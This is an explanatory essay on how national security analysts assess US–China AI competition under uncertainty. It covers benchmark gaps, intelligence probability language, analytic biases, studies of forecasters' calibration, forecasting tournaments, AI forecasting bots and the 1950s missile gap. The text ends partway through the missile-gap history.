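# How national security analysts and policymakers judge the AI race under uncertainty

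## What an assessment of AI competition has to judge

In national security work, an assessment is a reasoned judgement about a rival or a technology that analysts make from incomplete evidence to inform a decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a major subject of these assessments. The United States and China dominate the field, and both governments make major decisions about chip exports, research funding, weapons and diplomacy based partly on what they believe about each other. Most of the public evidence on how governments form those beliefs concerns American assessments of China, and far fewer Chinese assessments of the United States are public.

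### How far behind is China?

Analysts often have to judge how far China's best AI models trail America's. Stanford University's annual AI Index reported in April 2026 that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March, a figure Futurism quotes directly from the report. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, described the same result as a lead that was almost gone. Other analysts measure the gap in months.

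The 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The Next Web (2026) gives scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from China's ByteDance. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 39-point difference is meaningful, but expressing it as a percentage of the total score is almost meaningless. By the usual formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), the American model would win about 56 votes in 100 against the Chinese one. This is good evidence about present capability in everyday use, but weak evidence about hacking, weapons design or scientific research, which a government may care about more. The 2.7 percent figure is also not comparable with the gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points that The Next Web gives for May 2023, because that gap came from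 standard tests rather than votes.

A score on one date also leaves out the rate of progress. American and Chinese models have swapped the top place several times since early 2025, and a rival that is slightly behind calls for a different response if it is gaining than if it is slipping. The speed at which the technology advances matters too. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power, and think that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt it. Segal adds that if advanced AI can do much of the work of building its successors, the gap between leaders and followers could widen and stay wide.

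An assessment also has to judge intent, which is what a rival means to do, as distinct from capability, which is what it is able to do. Analysts can judge capability from test results, chips and money, but for intent they need speeches, plans, budgets and past conduct. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, testified to Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at about human level across nearly all intellectual tasks) (Chan, 2026). This is a judgement of intent, so Arena scores, which measure capability, could not confirm or refute it.

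Even exact answers on all of these points would not settle what a lead is worth. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, America's small lead means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to the OpenAI team behind *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), comparing an organisation that cannot assimilate the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is "wired shut". *AI and International Security* also describes a case in which a lead would be worth a great deal. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, a navy could have a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040. It might then be able to find missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. A lead of a few months could therefore have almost no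 military value or could undermine a nuclear deterrent, depending on how much AI speeds up other research.

### Who makes the assessments, and for whom

Intelligence agencies use both secret and public sources, and in the United States they do not recommend policy. Government testing bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute, run their own tests on models. Think tanks publish studies and testify, and some work under government contract. For example, the RAND Corporation developed the method in *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) for the Pentagon and applied it to 17 technology areas, including AI, in 18 months.

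AI companies also make assessments. Most of the insight into models' strengths and weaknesses is in the leading laboratories, as Segal points out, so governments depend on them. But the same companies sell the technology and gain or lose from the policies that follow. Both facts matter when reading the OpenAI paper.

The users of these assessments are presidents and their staffs, defence planners, the officials who write export controls, and legislators. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, defined intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action, and The Cipher Brief uses his definition to argue that analysis without a link to a decision is useless. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims about AI that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". None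 of the people the OpenAI team interviewed felt confident predicting the outcome.

### Stating how likely, and how sure

Kent also worried about vague words. In 1964 he proposed that analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency tie their standard phrases for likelihood, which analysts call words of estimative probability, to numbers. According to *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), "probable" in his scheme meant about 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93 percent.

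The present American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues to all US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) lays down two sets of terms for the same seven ranges:

| Likelihood terms | Probability terms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
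| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should keep to one set, and must add a note if they mix sets. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists still listed the January 2015 directive as current. Later amendments to it concern analysts' training and the official who hears complaints of bias.

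Some of the ranges are wide. "Likely", for example, covers probabilities from slightly above 50 percent to 80 percent. NATO's standard defines the same word as 60 to 90 percent, so allies who exchange assessments can agree on the wording while meaning different probabilities.

Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, including the number and reliability of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who has no idea whether a Chinese company is hiding a better model might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence. Low confidence means that one new report could change the estimate a lot, so it may be worth collecting more information before doing anything irreversible. ODNI forbids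 analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers would confuse the two.

Here is an invented sentence that breaks the rule: "We assess with high confidence that China will probably catch up in AI soon." It mixes confidence with likelihood, and nobody could ever check it, since "catch up" has no measure and "soon" has no date. A better version takes several sentences:

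> By the end of 2027, a Chinese company is likely to release a model that matches the best public American model on a named set of tests. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because public test results are plentiful, but we know little about unreleased models. We assume that Chinese companies keep their present access to chips, and would lower the estimate if that access fell sharply.

The longer version also gives the assumptions an argument depends on and the signs that would change it, both of which the directive requires.

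It is unclear how often analysts use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used it, and proposes replacing its seven steps with four. This is one person's memory, but the complaint is plausible for hurried emails and phone calls. The analyst's further criticism, that the scale demands precision to five percentage points, applies only to the two end steps, since the middle ones are 10 to 25 points wide.

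### Recurring errors

Suppose satellite pictures show a new data centre in western China with enough electricity for a very large training run, and an analyst has to judge what it is for. This hypothetical case can illustrate most of the ways assessments go wrong.

Overconfidence means expressing more certainty in judgements than their record of accuracy supports. An experiment with about 2,000 national security officials has measured this habit. An analyst is overconfident if she writes "almost certainly a training site" when only six in ten of her past "almost certain" calls came true. Mirror imaging means assuming that a rival shares one's own reasoning and goals. The analyst might conclude that because American companies build such sites in pursuit of AGI, the Chinese must be pursuing it too. Anchoring means relying too heavily on a first figure after better evidence arrives. If an early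 report guessed at 100,000 chips and later evidence points to 30,000, the analyst might lower her estimate only to 80,000.

Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a Chinese model makes headlines, for example, another breakthrough can seem closer than the evidence warrants. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. It can happen between drafts, as when "could train a leading model here" becomes "is training a leading model here" in the summary. An analyst may also test only one hypothesis. She may find many signs of a training run without asking whether the site would look the same if its owner meant to serve video to customers, or had overbuilt and left half the halls empty.

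American analysts made several of these errors together in 1950, when they failed to foresee China's entry into the Korean War. Corrado (2023), in *Biases blind us to the risk of Chinese military intervention in Korea*, describes the mirror imaging involved. Americans could not imagine that a poor country just out of a civil war would take on a nuclear-armed superpower, but Chinese leaders saw a threat at their border and thought a sudden attack worth the risk. China had also stayed out at earlier turning points, which analysts took as a sign that it was unwilling to fight. On November 24, General Douglas MacArthur flew along the Yalu River and declared that he saw no Chinese forces. Days later, hundreds of thousands of Chinese troops attacked. MacArthur's own observation had outweighed better but less vivid evidence, an error close to availability bias. Because Corrado chose a case in which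 the estimate failed, it shows how these errors do harm but not how common they are.

Several of ODNI's rules are meant to counter these habits. Analysts must assess plausible alternative explanations, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and explain how a new judgement differs from the last one, which makes it harder to keep an old figure without anyone noticing.

### False alarms and missed threats

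Korea was a false negative, meaning that analysts believed something was not true when it was. A false positive is the reverse, such as believing that a rival has a weapon it lacks. The two errors rarely do equal harm. In AI, a false negative might leave a country's power grid undefended against a rival's hacking system. A false positive might lead to wasted money, export controls that hurt one's own companies without any benefit, or the hurried release of unsafe systems.

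Missing a real threat and acting on a false alarm do different amounts of harm, so the probability at which a government should act need not be 50 percent. Let M be the harm from missing a real threat and F the harm from acting against a threat that does not exist. If acting in time prevents M, acting has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of the threat exceeds F/(F + M). When a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent.

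The harm from a missed threat or a false alarm should be weighed when deciding what to do, not when assessing how likely the threat is. An analyst who raises "unlikely" to "likely" because a miss would be terrible makes the reader count that harm twice, since the reader will weigh it again when deciding. With AI, a false alarm may also do enormous harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing for superintelligence could let a rival overtake, start a war, or cause humanity to lose control of AI altogether. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race and warn the United States against provoking one. If they are right, wrongly concluding that China is racing could lead the United States to start the race it fears, and the usual advice to err on the side of caution does not settle whether to act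 on a warning or hold back.

False alarms can also go uncorrected for years, because no attack occurs that would expose them. In the 1950s, RAND analysts overestimated Soviet nuclear striking power because they did not know that the engines of Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were unreliable. Few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. According to *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006), a handful of intelligence officers knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from passing it on, and readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

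### Judging both sides together

Net assessment grew out of failures of this kind. It examines both sides of a competition together over a long period. Bracken compares "net" to net profit, because the analyst sets one side's actions against the other's to see what is left. Andrew Marshall, its main developer, began the work at RAND and led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 until 2015. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) urged the government to revisit that decision. The Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget.

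Marshall objected above all to comparing countries by counting the same things on each side. Tables of soldiers and weapons, he wrote in 1966, are "an evasion of the problem of estimating military power", because they leave out what one country's forces can do against another's. Missile defences counter missiles, and good network security counters cyberattacks, so the useful comparison is often between one side's technology and a different technology on the other side. Results also depend on the situation, and Schmid and colleagues note that country A may be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

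Long-term trends matter as much. China's missile force changed little from one year to the next, but Bracken reported in 2006 that the number of missiles facing Taiwan had grown from almost none to more than 800 in 20 years. Marshall also refused to treat a state as one rational planner. Soviet design bureaus with political influence got more than their share of the money, and analysts who saw a careful strategy in the resulting weapons misunderstood the Soviet Union. Anyone who infers a Chinese master plan from the spending of rival provinces and companies risks making the same mistake.

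Schmid and colleagues adapted these ideas to individual technologies. Experts first establish the state of the art and measure each country's standing through patents, scientific publications, active organisations and patterns of collaboration. Officers, strategists and engineers next spend a day working out what the technology would do in particular military scenarios. Intelligence agencies then check the result, because patents and papers miss whatever a country keeps secret.

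### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Analysts can learn little about how much work AI models can do by counting them, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost and run in as many copies as the available chips allow. A missile, by contrast, is a physical object. Satellites can often photograph it or its launcher, and a second one costs about as much as the first. Some AI developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including the developers' rivals, who then become more capable too.

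Analysts disagree about what to count. According to Segal, the United States had 40 notable models in 2024 and China had 15, and in May 2025 the United States held about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, while China held 15 percent. By Futurism's figures, American private investment in 2025 was more than twenty times China's, though this excludes state money. The two countries' best models scored nearly the same on Arena. Each figure is a fair measure of something, so an official who wants to believe that America's lead is large, or that it is disappearing, can find one that supports that view.

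Private companies hold most of the evidence. Segal reports that the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. A defence ministry may have to ask a company what the company's newest model can do, and the company may not fully know. Since late 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer. Pruet and colleagues observe that such a model can fail at a task when given little computing power and succeed when given a lot. A test may therefore miss a dangerous ability because it gave the model too little computing power.

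The best systems may also be ones that no outsider has tested. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies can hold models back too. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger. Each could then enter a war believing it would probably win.

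## An experiment with 2,000 national security officials

If a general gives a battle a 70 percent chance of success and then loses, that one loss does not show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. A hundred such judgements would show how accurate generals are, because accurate ones should win about seventy of the battles. Governments rarely have that many judgements to check, because officials seldom put numbers on their beliefs, the events that matter most are rare, and many important judgements are secret. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, worked around these obstacles by surveying officials while they were on military education courses.

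Jeffrey Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth College, ran nineteen sessions between 2015 and 2023 at four military schools: the US National War College, Norway's school for defence intelligence, the NATO Defense College and the Canadian Forces College. The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and made about 63,000 judgements. Nearly three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most cohorts more than 90 percent of the students took part, so the sample was not limited to people who enjoy forecasting.

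Each survey listed 30 to 40 statements and asked for the chance that each was true. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, or whether more than thirty countries were in China's Belt and Road Initiative. Friedman could score these immediately because the answers already existed, though most participants did not know them. About 2,500 of the judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman randomly assigned some participants to answer with standard phrases such as "likely" instead of percentages.

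### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time (Friedman gives 58 percent at one point), whereas a well-calibrated person would have been right 90 percent of the time. Friedman also compares the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of geopolitical forecasting, and with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts.

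| Stated probability | True, officials | True, Good Judgment Project | True, Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials did about as badly as the online workers. They did much worse than the Good Judgment volunteers, but those volunteers answered different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of each judgement as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (f − o)², where o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose 57 percent of a batch of statements are true. Someone who says 90 percent each time scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the true ones and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on the false ones, so her average is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354. Someone who says 57 percent each time averages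 about 0.245. An answer of 50 percent scores 0.250 whether the statement is true or false. On average, a forecaster gets her best score by stating what she really believes rather than bluffing or hedging.

The officials' mean score was 0.280. About two-thirds of them scored worse than 0.250, the score they would have received by answering "50 percent" to everything. One in six scored worse than would be expected from picking probabilities at random. The officials did have relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. If they had been less certain of every answer, 96 percent of them would have scored better. Even when they said 0 or 100 percent, which they did nearly 7,000 times, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

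They were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Their estimates of 90 percent were 33 points too high, while their estimates of 10 percent were 22 points too low. The survey's wording could have caused this gap, so Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions and gave each participant one from each pair. For example, half judged the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 percent, but across 280 questions their sum averaged 110 percent and exceeded 100 percent in 244 cases.

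Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were suitable for centrifuges, but also for conventional rockets, which turned out to be their purpose. An analyst who has to divide 100 percent among centrifuges, rockets and everything else cannot rate every explanation as likely.

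The officials were at least as overconfident about the future as about the present. Those who answered in words were also overconfident, because 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Part of this overconfidence may be due to the questions. People usually grow more overconfident as problems get harder, and a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. The online workers' results fit that explanation. But Friedman found overconfidence in all nineteen cohorts and in virtually any subset of the questions, so the direction of the error is hard to doubt. Its size, 33 points at the 90 percent mark, is probably due in part to this kind of survey, and applying that figure to intelligence reports would be a mistake.

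### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a short text could reduce overconfidence. He gave it to 689 randomly chosen participants at the start of the survey, while the other 643 in the trial did not see it. He used the text to explain that earlier participants had been overconfident, show how far their probabilities were from the truth, and point out that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Reading it took two minutes on average. The group that read it had a mean Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others.

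This improvement took very little effort, but it may only reflect greater caution. The average distance between an answer and 50 percent fell from 28 points to 23, and Friedman attributes 91 percent of the gain to that change. A person can improve her score this way without learning anything about the subject. If 57 percent of a batch of statements are true, someone who answers 75 percent each time instead of 90 improves her expected score from 0.354 to about 0.278. Even the trained group did worse on average than 0.250, the score for always answering 50 percent. Each participant also took only one survey, so the trial cannot show whether the effect lasts, and Friedman notes that some interventions only prime people for a short time. The evidence for longer training is stronger. He cites a course of six videos that made intelligence analysts more accurate, and a one-hour online course that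 did the same for Good Judgment forecasters.

Friedman advises officials to treat something they think likely as closer to 60 percent than to 90. This warning against overconfidence could also do harm, because it would worsen the estimates of people who are already too cautious, as at least one group of intelligence analysts was.

### How real intelligence forecasts have scored

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as 1 in 10 that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts later established what had happened.

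The analysts' mean Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

> mean Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error
>
> 0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is the score of someone who knows only what share of all the statements came true and gives that probability every time. Discrimination is how much the analysts improved on that score by distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Calibration error is how much their score worsened because their probabilities were too high or too low. The analysts were mainly underconfident, since events they thought likely were usually more likely than they said. Mandel and Barnes later made the forecasts more extreme, changing 75 percent to 90 and 90 to 100, which cut the average distance from perfect calibration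 from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose the adjustment to fit these forecasts, so it might help less with new ones, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. Still, Friedman's advice would have moved these forecasts in the wrong direction.

Unlike Friedman's officials, who were overconfident, the Canadian analysts were underconfident, and Mandel and Barnes suggest accountability as a reason. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to their managers, and colleagues and other officials usually comment on the drafts. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, as one would expect if they feared the consequences of a mistake. They also wrote about countries they knew well and could choose what to predict, whereas Friedman's participants had to answer whatever he asked. Choosing their own questions may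 have raised the analysts' score, since a forecast that two countries will stay at peace for six months is usually right. But Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the underconfidence, because it was greater on the hard ones.

Other agencies have different records. Friedman summarises an analysis by Nicholas Miller, who found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates were very overconfident at first and improved over time. He also cites Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who scored 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

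Friedman measured first impressions, whereas a finished assessment has been through days or months of evidence, argument and editing. His survey is therefore weak evidence about whether finished assessments are overconfident. First impressions can survive that process, because people tend to stick close to their starting point, and discussion among like-minded people may make their views more extreme. But review can also remove overconfidence or, as in Canada, replace it with underconfidence.

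The survey may be better evidence about the people who read assessments. Friedman notes that senior officials rarely follow the written procedures that ordinary analysts use, and often decide on intuition. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, leading members of the Bush administration took for granted that American forces could easily stabilise the country. A well-calibrated "likely" in a report will not help much if the minister reads it as a certainty.

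Agencies could find out which error they make by tracking the accuracy of their forecasts, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most do not. According to Friedman, American agencies have traditionally resisted doing so because the results might expose analysts to excessive criticism. Without a record of accuracy, an agency cannot know whether its China analysts should be bolder or more careful.

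### What forecasting tournaments add

In a forecasting tournament, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions and gets a score. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored the best-known tournament, and the Good Judgment Project won it. The project collected nearly a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. It tested training and teamwork, and looked for the best way to combine many people's forecasts.

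Simple averaging did surprisingly well in the tournament at IARPA. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who helped organise it, told Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, that the average judgment of a large pool of people beat discussion among a group of experts. Giving more weight to people with good records improved the results slightly.

Averaging forecasts improves the Brier score only when the forecasts differ. Suppose one forecaster says 90 percent and another says 50, so that their average is 70. If the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25, a mean of 0.13, while the averaged forecast scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.81 and 0.25, a mean of 0.53, while the averaged forecast scores 0.49. The gain is 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts, so there would be no gain if both forecasters said 90 percent. Averaging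 the forecasts of ten analysts who have read the same reports and drawn the same conclusion may therefore be little better than using one analyst's forecast.

The skill of a crowd's forecasters matters as well as their number. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which uses data from a large, multiyear competition, found that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of ordinary ones. It made no clear difference whether they traded in a prediction market or worked in teams and stated their probabilities directly. The project called its best forecasters superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

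### Putting the AI race to forecasters

Forecasting tournaments need precise questions, and "Will tensions between the United States and China rise?" is too vague. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University launched a forecasting project called Foretell to get round this problem. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) replaced "tensions" with four measurable quantities: trade between the two countries, a class of American visa for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. CSET asked Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict each quantity and compared their answers with a projection of the past trend.

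For 2021 they expected trade of $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Page and colleagues divided that gap by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, $156 billion, which gave a departure of 0.9. The average departure across the four measures was 0.6 in the direction of greater tension. If trade had a weight of one half and airspace incursions a weight of one tenth, the average would be 0.8. The method turns a vague question into forecasts that anyone can check, but someone still has to choose the measures and their weights.

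Foretell later became INFER, at the University of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops where government experts broke problems such as disruption to chip supplies into questions for the crowd, which included 85 paid forecasters. INFER also asked its own forecasters and those of Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's programme, some of the same AI questions.

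INFER's scores provide little information about the AI race. Late in 2024, seven of the top ten people on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard had forecast on only one question, so luck may have strongly affected their rankings. The scores also compare forecasters only with each other, so they do not show whether the crowd would have beaten government analysts.

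Other tournaments have produced clearer results, and in one of them good forecasters badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how well language models would do on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent respectively, while the superforecasters had given them only 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

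Good forecasters usually lean towards the status quo, because most things change slowly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, instructs its own AI forecasters to do the same. This habit may have made the superforecasters less accurate about a technology that was changing fast. However, the three misses are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores.

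Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. The best score was 0.60 at the time of the forecast, and it rose to 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, the median forecast was 88 percent, but the best model reached only 80.9 percent. Officials therefore cannot correct AI forecasts by always assuming faster progress.

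Metaculus has also scored its users' forecasts about AI. In an early review of yes-or-no questions, their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, modestly better than the 0.250 for always saying 50 percent. At least one question concerned China directly. In dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, 136 forecasters gave a combined probability of 83 percent, and Metaculus resolved the question as "yes" in May 2024. One correct forecast is slight evidence of skill, and whether this one was correct depends on what counts as a frontier lab.

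### AI forecasters

Governments may soon get many of their forecasts from AI. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. In four contests between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26, a difference far too small to show that the humans were better forecasters.

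The best individual people still forecast better than bots, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest. Yet in September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines. Choosing good forecasters matters for machines too, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own test, although it had last collected human forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, disputes this. *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not equalled the company's forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is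 small. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters won every contest by a large margin, which does not fit the 2026 results.

Good Judgment's stronger objection is that the questions are short-term. The spring contest covered questions that Metaculus could settle within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. An intelligence agency could use AI to make and update hundreds of forecasts like these at little cost. But success on them does not show that AI can judge what a rival is hiding now or what it will be able to do in five years.

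### Why the biggest questions resist scoring

A long-range forecast may be scored too late to be useful. In April 2021 Foretell opened *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021), a question about China's chip imports in 2022. The answer came in August 2023, after the United States had put sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Likewise, nobody in 2026 can use a forecast about 2035 to decide whose judgement to trust. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined a tournament on AI progress with 111 questions, some of which ran for more than six years, and only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. Short-range questions are answered first, and skill at those may not carry over to the rest. Matheny gave the timing of future AI abilities as an example of a problem where precise forecasts are out of reach because researchers are so divided.

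Forecasts of rare events are also hard to judge. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a major AI disaster at 1 percent and another at 5 percent. Their advice might differ greatly, but ten years without a disaster would do little to show who was right, since the chance of that is about 90 percent if the first analyst is right and 60 percent if the second is. The Brier score is little help, because in each year without a disaster the first analyst scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0025, both close to a perfect score of 0.

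Many judgements are also too vague to check, or are not forecasts at all. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements from the Canadian reports and could score only 1,514, or 39 percent. Some had no number attached, and others were worded too loosely for the experts to tell whether they had come true. A quarter were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did. Any judgement of China's motives for building AI would also be an explanation.

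Another 15 percent were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), as many policy questions are. A government deciding whether to tighten export controls needs to know what China would do in either case, but it can observe only one of them.

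## The missile gap and other nuclear-age estimates

Old assessments are easier to check than current ones because governments have declassified many of them and historians now know what the rival had. The best-documented case is the "missile gap". Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. US agencies recorded their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, joint reports in which an agency can dissent in a footnote. In February 1960, the agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

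### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The missile scare grew out of an earlier one about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection for the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that describes both. In July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, estimated from the Moscow factory's floor space how many more it could make, and added the output of a second factory they expected the Soviets to build. The official estimate in 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

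CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the official figure.

Before the agencies had settled the argument, the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Analysts dropped the bomber forecast. By Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. That December's Special National Intelligence Estimate (1957) defined a "substantial" force as 500 ICBMs and acknowledged that the definition was arbitrary.

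The 1958 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* judged that Soviet industry could put 100 ICBMs into service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Analysts had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy them. A footnote explained that they had picked both numbers arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to predict how many missiles the Soviets would have. The warning had little effect on the public debate. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by announcing that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

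### How the agencies differed

The first contrary evidence came from Soviet missile tests. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but American sensors had detected only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. In the February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, analysts accepted this and tried to judge what the Soviets planned to build, not the most they could build. But a CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection shows that the analysts still based their range on production capacity, taking the low end from the output of one factory and the high end from the output of two.

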